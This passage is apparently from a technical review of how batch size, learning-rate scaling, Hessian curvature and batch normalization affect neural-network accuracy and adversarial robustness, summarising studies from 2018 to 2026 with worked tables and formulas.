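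The study therefore tests only what happens when the batch size increases and nothing else changes. The result seems reproducible. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, followed the same recipe and found the same downward trend in FGSM accuracy, though with different values. But this design cannot separate the effect of batch size from the effect of a learning rate that is too low for the batch.

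Yao and colleagues tried learning-rate scaling in one preliminary experiment, on C1 with much larger batches. They compared ordinary training, the method of Goyal and colleagues, and adversarial training. The table gives clean test accuracy.

| Batch size | Baseline | Scaled learning rate | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 75.6% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| 10,000 | 75.6% | 10% | 76.0% |
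| 25,000 | 70.2% | 10% | 74.1% |
| 50,000 | 55.2% | 10% | 71.2% |

Adversarial training helped most at the largest batch sizes, recovering 16 points when the batch contained the entire training set. The researchers asked for more extensive tests before anyone claimed that it beats other methods.

The scaled runs at batch sizes of 10,000 and above failed to train, since 10% is the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. A follow-up paper by Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), *Large Batch Size Training of Neural Networks with Adversarial Training and Second-Order Information*, reports that the scaling method works at moderate batch sizes and diverges at large ones. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, scaling raised accuracy from 81.0% to 84.6% at a batch size of 640 and gave 10% at 16,000. A diverged run shows that the learning rate was too high, but a rate between the baseline and the fully scaled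 value might still have trained well.

Only one scaled run in the 2018 study worked. It used a batch size of 8,000 and matched the baseline on clean images, but the table does not include its robust accuracy. The robustness measurements on C1 stop at a batch size of 2,048, and all come from networks that started at the same learning rate.

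## Batch-size comparisons with every setting tuned

Yao and colleagues gave every batch size the same starting learning rate. Other researchers have tuned the settings for each batch size before comparing them. They measured clean accuracy or loss, and some measured curvature, but they did not attack their networks with adversarial examples. Their results show how much of the large-batch accuracy gap and the rise in curvature comes from the settings rather than the batch size.

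### What a fair comparison needs

Changing the batch size can change the best learning rate, momentum, learning-rate schedule and amount of regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay). In a tuned comparison, researchers search over these settings separately at each batch size, with the same number of trial runs, and compare the best results. If the best run lies at the edge of the range they searched, a better one may lie outside it, so they widen the range and search again.

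The invented numbers below show why the separate search matters. They give the test accuracy of one network after the same number of epochs at two batch sizes.

| Learning rate | Batch size 64 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 87.0% |
| 0.4 | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| 0.8 | 84.0% | 92.8% |
| 3.2 | Diverges | Diverges |

A researcher tunes the learning rate at a batch size of 64 and picks 0.1. Reusing 0.1 at a batch size of 2,048 makes the large batch appear 6 points less accurate, and scaling the rate linearly to 3.2 makes the large-batch run diverge. Tuning at 2,048 instead and reusing that rate, 0.8, at 64 makes the small batch appear 8.8 points less accurate. When the researcher tunes the rate separately for each batch size, the gap is 0.2 points.

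The researchers also have to fix a training budget. Small-batch runs make more updates than large-batch runs over the same number of epochs, but process fewer examples over the same number of steps. A claim that one batch size is more accurate therefore means little without the training budget.

### A search at every batch size

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of network, dataset and training algorithm. The datasets ranged from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences, and the networks from small fully connected ones to ResNet-50 and Transformers. At each batch size they ran 100 trials that did not diverge, or 50 for three of the language workloads, varying the learning rate, the momentum and, for networks that needed one, the decay schedule. They recorded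 how many steps the fastest trial took to reach a fixed validation error.

The curve of training steps against batch size had the same shape for every workload. At first, each doubling of the batch size halved the number of steps, which Shallue and colleagues call perfect scaling. Further increases saved progressively fewer steps, until a larger batch saved none. Perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16 for some workloads and 8,192 for others, and the largest useful batch size ranged from about 512 to 65,536.

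The optimizer explains some of the variation. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16 with plain SGD and 256 with Nesterov momentum. An earlier study found that this network's accuracy fell at batch sizes above 16, but it used only plain SGD and a fixed number of epochs. The network's design also mattered. ResNet-50 could use much larger batches on ImageNet than a VGG network could. Dataset size had no consistent effect.

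Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches lower the accuracy a network can reach. In the most direct test, they trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for up to 25 hours per trial, until more training hardly helped. The remaining differences between batch sizes were so small that they could have come from chance or imperfect tuning. The researchers could not train a Transformer on news text long enough to reach that point. For that model, large batches did better when training steps were limited, and small batches did better when epochs were limited.

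Large batches sometimes needed extra regularization. ResNet-50 on ImageNet could not reach the target error of 25% at batch sizes above 16,384 until the researchers added label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no visible effect at small ones. A stronger penalty on large weights and random noise added to the gradient had both failed. This result agrees with the idea that gradient noise from small batches acts as a regularizer, and it shows that another regularizer can replace that noise.

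The scaling rules predicted the best learning rates poorly. Shallue and colleagues found that the best effective learning rate, η/(1 − m) for learning rate η and momentum m, tended to grow with the batch size, but it often followed neither the linear nor the square-root rule, and in some cases it fell. For the Transformer, the best approach as the batch size grew was to raise the momentum while holding the learning rate steady or lowering it, which rules for the learning rate alone don't cover. The best settings for the Transformer were also close to those at which training diverged. Shallue and colleagues recommended retuning everything whenever the batch size changes.

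They applied the same reasoning to the 2016 experiments by Keskar and colleagues, who had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes. Keskar and colleagues had presumably also computed batch-normalization statistics over the whole batch, which would have given the two networks slightly different loss functions.

Shallue and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their protocol. They chose the search ranges by hand and ran a second search for batch sizes that missed the target in the first, usually the large ones. They also counted only the best trial, so a batch size at which one trial in 100 succeeded looked as good as one at which all 100 did. This matters to anyone who can't run 100 trials. At a fixed number of epochs, the Transformer trained quickly over a narrower range of settings as the batch grew, so a small search is more likely to miss that range at large batch sizes.

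### The critical batch size

The point where larger batches stop helping depends on how noisy the gradient is. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived it from the second-order expansion of the loss. Let g be the gradient over all the data, H the Hessian and C the covariance of the gradients of single examples. After one SGD step with learning rate η and batch size B, the expected loss is

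L − η|g|² + ½η² · [ gᵀHg + tr(HC)/B ].

The term with |g|² is the gain from moving downhill. The terms in brackets are the cost of curvature, first along the true gradient and then along the random error, which shrinks as B grows. Minimising over η gives the best learning rate:

η_best = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with η_max = |g|²/(gᵀHg) and B_noise = tr(HC)/(gᵀHg).

When the batch size B is far below the gradient noise scale B_noise, η_best is almost proportional to B, which is the linear scaling rule. When B is far above B_noise, η_best levels off at η_max, which depends only on curvature along the gradient. With B_noise = 1,000, doubling the batch from 100 to 200 raises the best learning rate by 83%, while doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it by 5%. The loss reduction per step grows and levels off in the same way.

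Over a whole training run, McCandlish and colleagues found that the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss follow

(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S_min is the fewest steps that any batch size needs and E_min the fewest examples. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min. If a task needs at least 1,000 steps and at least a million examples, its critical batch size is 1,000, and the formula gives these costs:

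| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |

At the critical batch size, B_crit, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of training examples. In theory, B_crit should be about equal to the noise scale. To test this, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks at many batch sizes and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They estimated the noise scale with the simpler ratio tr(C)/|g|², which assumes equal curvature in all directions. The table includes Dota 1v1, a one-on-one version of a computer game that OpenAI trained agents to play.

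| Task | Critical batch size, early in training | Critical batch size, average | Noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Billion Word text (in tokens) | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 1v1 (in frames) | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The prediction is right to within about a factor of ten, while the critical batch size varies by a factor of more than 10,000 between tasks. The critical batch size grows during training because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, but the differences between examples remain.

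Yao and colleagues used a single learning rate in their 2018 robustness study, but the best rate may have differed greatly between batch sizes. McCandlish and colleagues measured a critical batch size of about 900 on CIFAR-10, although with a different network. If the critical batch size of C1, the small network in the 2018 study, was also about 900, its best learning rate at a batch size of 2,048 would be about 40 times its best rate at 16.

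The theory is about how fast the training loss falls and does not directly predict accuracy on new data. McCandlish and colleagues compared batch sizes mainly by training performance. They also measured test error on the small image datasets, and the critical batch sizes generally changed little.

### Standard optimizers at very large batch sizes

Some engineers concluded that very large batches need special optimizers. LARS adds separate normalization of each layer's update to SGD with momentum, and LAMB does the same for Adam, the optimizer Keskar and colleagues had used. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), Nado, Shallue and colleagues tuned SGD with momentum and Adam as thoroughly as others had tuned LARS and LAMB.

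Their first test trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a batch size of 32,768 for only 2,512 steps, or 64 epochs, with a target of 75.9% validation accuracy. In 50 runs each, LARS and Nesterov momentum both had a median accuracy of 75.97%. LARS reached the target 35 times and Nesterov momentum 34 times. Goyal and colleagues, using the linear rule with a fixed momentum, had lost accuracy at half this batch size, even with 90 epochs.

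Nado and colleagues had to change several settings together. A simplified version of their recipe reached 75.92% with a peak learning rate of 7.05 and a momentum of about 0.976, for an effective learning rate of about 294. The linear rule of Goyal and colleagues would give a learning rate of 12.8 with a momentum of 0.9, for an effective rate of 128. The tuned run therefore used a lower learning rate than the rule recommends but a higher effective one. Nesterov momentum did better when the learning rate rose during warmup with the square of the step number, while LARS did better with a linear warmup. Using the wrong shape lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points for each.

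With 6,000 steps instead of 2,512, most of this care was unnecessary. Nesterov momentum reached 76.7% and LARS 76.9% with a simple schedule and a search over only the initial learning rate and weight decay. Adam reached 76.2% to 76.4%. LAMB matched Adam when the researchers exempted the batch-normalization and bias parameters from it, but reached only 27.3% without that exemption. Nado and colleagues concluded that large-batch training is not inherently unstable, and that a tight limit on steps makes tuning hard.

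They found the same for BERT, a language model. After pretraining with a batch size of 32,768 for 15,625 steps, Adam scored 91.58 on a question-answering test and LAMB scored 91.48. Adam had done worse in earlier work partly because widely copied code omitted one of the algorithm's standard corrections and had a jump in its learning-rate schedule.

Muon is a newer optimizer that adjusts the update of each weight matrix so that it has a similar size in every direction. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) compares it with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, on a Llama-type language model with 320 million parameters. Batch sizes ran from 32 to 4,096, and every run processed the same number of tokens (word pieces). Muon reached a lower training loss at every batch size, and its advantage grew with batch size. Smaller batches gave a lower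 loss with every optimizer, but with the number of tokens fixed, as with a fixed number of epochs, the small-batch runs also made far more updates.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model, with about 8 billion parameters active per token, on a trillion tokens. A run using Muon at twice the batch size of an AdamW baseline finished with a lower training loss and better scores on later tests. The larger-batch runs ramped up their batch size early in training, with the learning rate roughly proportional to √B. This fits the finding of McCandlish and colleagues that the critical batch size grows as the loss falls. The baseline had no such ramp-up, so the Muon run differed from it in optimizer, batch size and schedule. Tuning every setting at each batch size would presumably cost too much for a model this large.

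Language-model experiments provide little evidence about the accuracy gap reported in 2016, because pretraining usually passes over most of its text only once or a few times and a lower training loss mostly reflects faster learning.

### Training without gradient noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the largest possible batch, all 50,000 training images. Their small-batch baseline, with 128 images per batch, reached 95.70% validation accuracy after 300 epochs (117,000 steps). They added changes to the full-batch recipe one after another, keeping random data augmentation throughout.

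| Full-batch recipe | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings as the small-batch baseline | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, slower warmup, peak learning rate 0.4 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, peak learning rate 0.8 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed over blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit, here 0.25, which in effect lowers the learning rate wherever the loss is steep. With clipping, the training loss was about as low as in the baseline, but accuracy was still almost two points lower.

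The gradient penalty closed most of the remaining gap. Earlier theory had shown that small-batch SGD with a finite learning rate behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(w) + (η/4M) · Σ ‖∇L_b(w)‖²,

where the sum runs over the M batches b in an epoch and L_b is the average loss on one of them. The second part is large when batches pull the weights in different directions, even if the pulls cancel over the whole dataset. A full batch has only the overall gradient, so it lacks this pressure. Geiping and colleagues split the training set into fixed blocks and added the penalty explicitly. Adding it to the small-batch baseline made no significant difference, presumably because small batches already supply it.

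The linear rule would have set the learning rate at 39, and the square-root rule at about 2. Full-batch training worked well with peak rates between 0.4 and 1.6. The same settings also worked for deeper ResNets and a DenseNet, which slightly beat their small-batch baselines.

To remove the remaining randomness, Geiping and colleagues replaced random augmentation with a fixed dataset ten times larger. Full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Without any augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD at its default settings and 90.07% for SGD after retuning. Small-batch training can therefore also look worse than it is if it isn't tuned for the task.

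The experiment shows that gradient noise is not necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10. Large batches may still reduce accuracy by themselves, since the successful recipe needed ten times as many epochs and a penalty that imitates small batches. Geiping and colleagues also cite two studies from 2020. In one, a significant gap remained after a grid search over learning rates, and in the other, no amount of tuning brought full-batch training up to the level of SGD. These findings are consistent with the experiment if closing the gap takes regularization as well as the right learning rate.

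### What tuning does to curvature

Plots of the loss along a random direction showed a sharper minimum for the unmodified full-batch network than for the SGD one. With the clipping and the penalty, the full-batch minimum looked about as flat as the SGD one. *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019) had earlier reported a similar change in eigenvalues. Adding noise shaped like that of small batches lowered the top Hessian eigenvalue of large-batch networks, in some cases to about the small-batch level. In both experiments accuracy and flatness could improve together, so neither experiment can separate the two.

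Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) did separate them in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. They trained a VGG-11 network without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, using batch sizes of 100 and 5,000 and a range of learning rates. They continued every run to 99% training accuracy and averaged the results over five random seeds.

At both batch sizes, higher learning rates gave a lower top eigenvalue λ₁. For the large batch, λ₁ lay close to the stability limit 2/η, which is 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 40 at 0.05. Test accuracy rose with the learning rate for the small batch, but for the large batch it levelled off, so flatter solutions were no longer more accurate. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with about the same λ₁. Batch size therefore affected accuracy in some way that λ₁ did not capture.

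In a second experiment, Kaur and colleagues raised B and η together, keeping B/η constant. At B/η = 20,000, for example, they compared learning rates from 0.005 to 0.025, with batch sizes from 100 to 500. Test accuracy hardly changed, as the linear rule predicts, but λ₁ was lower for the larger batches. This result favours the stability account, because the noise account predicts equal curvature at equal η/B.

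It also means that increasing the batch size can either raise or lower weight curvature. Curvature rises with batch size when the learning rate is held fixed, as Yao and colleagues found, but falls when the learning rate is scaled linearly with batch size. In a different experiment, Kaur and colleagues trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that seeks weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, and found lower eigenvalues at both batch sizes. SAM improved accuracy for the small batch but slightly reduced it for the large one. When the network had batch normalization, SAM improved accuracy at both.

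Regularization can move accuracy and curvature in the same direction, contrary to the flat-minima explanation. Kaur and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropping 70% of units gave a lower λ₁ than dropping 10%, but worse accuracy. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) reports that regularized DenseNets on CIFAR-100 tended to have a higher λ₁ than unregularized ones and were more accurate. Larger batches still raised λ₁, as in other studies.

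Kaur and colleagues swept the learning rate but used no schedules, and they computed the top Hessian eigenvalue, λ₁, on only part of the training set. Their conclusions apply only to λ₁, which rescaling the weights can change, and other measures of flatness might predict generalization better.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested a measure that avoids the rescaling problem. Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss when each weight may move only in proportion to its own size:

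max L(w + δ) − L(w), with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ|.

The three rescaled networks from the discussion of Dinh and colleagues, with weight pairs (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01), show why this works. Raising both weights by 10% changes the output from 1 to 1.21 in each network, so all three get the same score. To find the maximum, the researchers adapted AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD to search over weights instead of images. They also normalized the network's output scores in some tests, because a network can lower its loss and sharpness just by becoming more confident.

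One of their main tests used 56 vision Transformers that another group had trained on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. For each pair of models, they checked whether the sharper one had the higher test error. The correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. Across their wider set of experiments, which included networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned image and language models, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error. A higher learning rate improved accuracy in some setups and reduced it in others, so the direction of the link between flatness and accuracy also varied between setups.

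Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested networks on data that differed from the training data, including altered versions of ImageNet. In several cases the sharper networks made fewer errors. These test sets change the source or appearance of the images, but the changes were not chosen to fool a particular network, so the results do not measure robust accuracy.

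## Robustness measured again under other learning rates and attacks, 2019–2025

The tuned comparisons did not include adversarial attacks. Since 2019, a few researchers have attacked naturally trained networks after changing both the learning rate and the batch size. In the closest follow-up, the drop in robustness at large batch sizes nearly disappeared when the learning rate was increased in proportion to the batch size.

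### Three recipes for the same networks

Kamath and colleagues presented their first experiments at a workshop in 2019. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *How do SGD hyperparameters in natural training affect adversarial robustness?*, extended them. They reused M1 and C1 from Yao and colleagues and added ResNet-18 and a small network they call StdCNN, which has four convolutional layers, dropout and no batch normalization. They trained M1 and StdCNN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and C1 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, always on unperturbed images. Every run lasted 100 epochs and followed one of three recipes:

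- The 2018 recipe, as Kamath and colleagues describe it, starts at a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum 0.9 and halves the rate every five epochs.
- The fixed-rate recipe keeps the learning rate at 0.01 for every batch size.
- The constant-ratio recipe keeps η/B at 0.00015625, which gives a learning rate of 0.01 at a batch size of 64 and 0.32 at 2,048.

The fixed-rate and constant-ratio recipes use no weight decay or learning-rate decay and, in the main comparison, no momentum. The researchers then attacked each network with FGSM and 40-step PGD, setting ε to 0.3 for the two greyscale datasets and 0.02 for CIFAR-10.

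Under the 2018 recipe, weight curvature rose with batch size and FGSM accuracy fell, as in the original study. Kamath and colleagues do not explain why their accuracies under attack differed from the original values, but some difference is unsurprising because they trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 50,000 and used random crops and flips. They also report that clean accuracy fell as the batch grew, whereas C1's clean accuracy in the 2018 tables stayed within 2.5 points. Yao and colleagues had trained until the loss was very low. The replication trained for a fixed 100 epochs, which does not guarantee a low loss, so some of its large-batch networks may have been undertrained.

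With a fixed learning rate, robust accuracy also dropped as batch size grew. When the learning rate was scaled in proportion to batch size, clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy, PGD accuracy and the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights stayed nearly level, with or without batch normalization.

### How much training each recipe gives

Halving the learning rate every five epochs uses it up quickly. Over 100 epochs, the 2018 recipe is worth

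5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2¹⁹) ≈ 10

epochs at the full rate, and 97% of that is over by epoch 25. With 40,000 training images and a batch size of 2,048, an epoch has about 20 steps, so the whole run amounts to about 195 full-rate steps. At a batch size of 16 it amounts to 25,000.

The sum of the learning rates over all steps in a run roughly measures how far training can move the weights. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective learning rate by ten, so the 2018 recipe counts as ten epochs at 0.1. The table gives the totals for CIFAR-10.

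| Batch size | Steps per epoch | 2018 recipe | Fixed rate | Constant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 625 | 625 | 625 | 625 |
| 512 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 625 |
| 2,048 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 625 |

The three recipes agree at a batch size of 64. At 2,048, the 2018 and fixed-rate recipes have one thirty-second of the movement and one thirty-second of the noise-to-movement ratio η/B that the constant-ratio recipe has. Either reduction could cause the drop in robustness at large batch sizes, and the experiment cannot separate their effects because the constant-ratio recipe restores both at once.

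This arithmetic also raises a doubt about the 2018 batch-size comparison. If Yao and colleagues used the halving schedule there, their C1 network reached a training loss of 0.001 at a batch size of 2,048 in the equivalent of about 244 full-rate steps on 50,000 images. Longer training would not have helped a run that fell short, because the learning rate had already shrunk to almost nothing.

### The stability limit at a learning rate of 0.32

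Without momentum, gradient descent can settle only where the top Hessian eigenvalue is below 2/η. The table lists this limit for the constant-ratio recipe next to the weight curvature that Yao and colleagues measured in 2018 at the same batch sizes.

| Batch size | Constant-ratio learning rate | Limit 2/η | C1 in 2018 | M1 in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.02 | 100 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| 512 | 0.08 | 25 | 16.88 | 5.84 |
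| 1,024 | 0.16 | 12.5 | 51.67 | 21.24 |
| 2,048 | 0.32 | 6.25 | 80.18 | 44.30 |

At a batch size of 2,048, C1's 2018 curvature is almost 13 times the limit. Training at a learning rate of 0.32 would push the weights out of a minimum that sharp, regardless of gradient noise. So at the two largest batch sizes, scaling the learning rate is enough to rule out the sharp minima of 2018.

The limit explains only part of the result. A limit of 6.25 would still let C1's curvature rise to about ten times its 2018 value at a batch size of 16, but Kamath and colleagues saw hardly any rise. The noise account predicts this because η/B did not change. However, Kaur and colleagues had found that curvature falls when batch size and learning rate rise together.

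### A sharper network that was harder to fool

Kamath and colleagues also found a case that goes against the 2018 explanation. When they trained StdCNN on Fashion-MNIST at a fixed learning rate of 0.01, the top eigenvalue rose with batch size, as it had elsewhere, but so did accuracy under both FGSM and PGD. They concluded that a rise in curvature alone cannot explain changes in robustness.

One such case refutes a strict rule, though a tendency could survive it. Undertraining may explain this one. At a batch size of 2,048, the fixed-rate recipe trains on Fashion-MNIST for about 27 steps per epoch at a rate of 0.01, and dropout slows the fit further. An undertrained network is less confident, and cross-entropy curvature is higher where confidence is lower. Because its weights have moved less, its class scores may also change more gently with the input, which would make it harder to attack.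 The researchers report no training losses, so this remains a guess. If it is right, measured curvature can rise for reasons unrelated to robustness, which still supports their conclusion.

### Momentum, and what the experiments leave open

Kamath and colleagues repeated the fixed-rate runs with momentum of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Higher momentum improved clean and robust accuracy and lowered curvature on M1, StdCNN, C1 and ResNet-18. The effective learning rates were 0.01, 0.0125, 0.02 and 0.1, so the benefit again seems to come from raising a learning rate that was too low. By Smith and Le's noise scale, momentum of 0.9 at a batch size of 640 is equivalent to no momentum at a batch size of 64.

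With a constant ratio, momentum made little difference. It lowered curvature slightly in most cases, but the flatter networks were not consistently more accurate or more robust. Like the Fashion-MNIST result, though less strongly, this suggests that small changes in curvature do not lead to corresponding changes in robustness.

The papers present accuracies and eigenvalues only in plots, so "nearly level" is hard to check. A line can also be level because accuracy is close to zero, which is a real risk under 40-step PGD with an ε as large as 0.3. The networks are small, with ResNet-18 the largest. The researchers tried a single ratio and did not search for the best learning rate at each batch size, so another ratio might give a different trend. They started every run at its full learning rate without warmup, which apparently worked here, but skipping warmup on ImageNet had lowered accuracy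 by more than a point.

The 2020 paper also contains pseudocode that updates the weights after every example. This is presumably a mistake, because without momentum this procedure would give the same result at every batch size, and the fixed-rate results change with batch size.

### Transfer and query attacks on a ResNet-18

Kamath and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model's weights, whereas Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied attackers who do not. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. They changed one setting at a time from this baseline and averaged the results over three runs.

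They used two attacks, each with ε = 8/255 on 1,000 test images. For the transfer attack, they trained ten substitute networks of various designs at default settings and built adversarial examples to fool them as a group. For the query attack, they ran Square Attack, the random-search method from AutoAttack, with up to 500 queries per image. The table gives their results for single networks.

| Setting changed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
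|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |
| Batch size 32 | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| Batch size 128 | 95% | 0% | 34% |
| Batch size 512 | 94% | 2% | 33% |
| Batch size 1,024 | 93% | 12% | 36% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

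A lower learning rate or a larger batch helped against the transfer attack, the opposite of what the 2018 study found for white-box FGSM. The query attack did less damage at higher learning rates. Batch size had little effect on the query attack, whether the defender used one network or averaged the scores of several, each trained on all the data. With seven such networks, accuracy under this attack was between 47% and 50% at every batch size.

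The table lists the default settings twice, once as a learning rate of 0.1 and once as a batch size of 128, but accuracy under the query attack is 26% in one row and 34% in the other. Zimmer and Karame also report 28% and 29% for the same settings in their weight decay and momentum results. Accuracy can therefore differ by up to eight points with no change in settings, which is as much as it varies across all the batch sizes.

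Much of the benefit of a high learning rate against query attacks may come from better training in general, because accuracy on clean images changed by a similar amount. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 reduced accuracy by 13 points under the query attack and by 12 points on clean images. On ImageNet, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 added 22 points to both. Images that the network already misclassifies normally count as successful attacks, so lower clean accuracy also lowers measured robustness.

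The same problem affects groups of networks trained on separate parts of the data. For five networks each trained on a fifth of the images, raising the batch size from 32 to 2,048 lowered accuracy under the query attack from 48% to 31%. Clean accuracy also fell by 17 points, from 91% to 74%. Each network had so little data that a batch of 2,048 left about four steps per epoch.

### Why a less accurate network can resist transferred examples

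An adversarial example transfers when the substitute and target networks respond similarly to changes in the input. Zimmer and Karame measured this similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two networks' input gradients. They trained the substitute at a learning rate of 0.1. The median cosine was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates. It approached zero as the target's learning rate fell, meaning that the substitute's gradient gave almost no information about the target's.

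A network trained with unusual settings is protected partly because it differs from the attacker's substitutes, which were all trained with default settings. An attacker who trained substitutes at a low learning rate might succeed more often, but the main experiments do not test this.

The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation, in which a target with a more sharply curved loss in its inputs is harder to attack by transfer. They derive an upper bound on the probability that an example transfers. It is a sum of two fractions, one for each network, of the form

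ξ / ( L_min − εG · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε² ).

Here ξ is the network's average loss, L_min is the smallest loss it assigns to a wrong label, G is its largest input gradient, S is the greatest gradient similarity between the two networks, and σ is the input curvature. A lower similarity S makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller, as they argue. But a higher curvature σ makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger, the reverse of their claim, so only the similarity part of the argument supports the measurements.

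Neither black-box attack measures worst-case robustness. True robust accuracy cannot be higher than the lower of the two black-box scores, apart from sampling error. The network trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 scored 48% against the transfer attack, but its true robust accuracy is at most about 13%. The ceiling is about 27% for a batch size of 2,048 and zero for a batch size of 32. The 27% ceiling is loose, since a naturally trained network usually scores close to zero under white-box PGD at 8/255. The main results include no white-box attack to test this.

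The table can also be used to test the effect of η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. A batch size of 2,048 at a rate of 0.1 has the same ratio, and so the same total learning rate per epoch, as a batch size of 128 at 0.00625. The batch-128 networks trained at rates on either side of this, 0.004 and 0.008, scored 5% and 1% against the transfer attack, compared with 27% for the large-batch network. All three had clean accuracy of 91% to 93%. Equal ratios therefore did not give equal robustness to this attack.

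Zimmer and Karame finally searched all four settings together, trying 100 combinations for each arrangement of networks. The best single network had a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.13. It scored 87% on clean images, 51% against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks. The best batch size was 1,024 for the group trained on all the data and 32 for both kinds of group trained on separate parts, so the results do not favor large or small batches in general. Because the search looked for the best combination overall, it does not show how well each batch size performs at its own best settings.

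### Batch normalization as a confounder

In a network with batch normalization, changing the batch size changes both the gradient noise and the normalization statistics, which fluctuate more from step to step when the batch is small. C1, C2 and ResNet-18 all have batch normalization.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) showed in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalization affects robustness even when the batch size stays the same. They trained networks with and without it and attacked them with 20-step PGD, using ε = 0.03 on rescaled pixel values. This is about 4/255 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The wide ResNet otherwise without batch normalization kept one such layer before the classifier and used Fixup, a way of choosing starting weights that lets deep residual networks train without normalization.

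| Network and data | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers, SVHN | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG, 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |

Batch normalization raised clean accuracy by one or two points and cut robust accuracy by 5 to 17. Training the normalized VGG networks at a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01 did not recover the lost robustness, so a higher rate does not always solve the problem. To check that the attack was strong enough, the researchers doubled the number of PGD steps, which lowered the accuracy of a 16-layer network by only 0.4 points.

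Normalization may discard information that a network could have used to tell a clear example from an ambiguous one. Subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation removes differences in overall level and spread between inputs. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) proposes a modified normalization to address another weakness, that adversarial images shift the statistics on which the layers rely.

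Galloway and colleagues also varied the batch size. They trained fully connected networks of different depths on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.00001 times the batch size, which kept η/B constant. In normalized networks of up to about 25 layers, robustness fell as the batch size grew. Networks without normalization showed no such trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, although the deepest ones failed to train at large batch sizes until the researchers lowered the learning rate.

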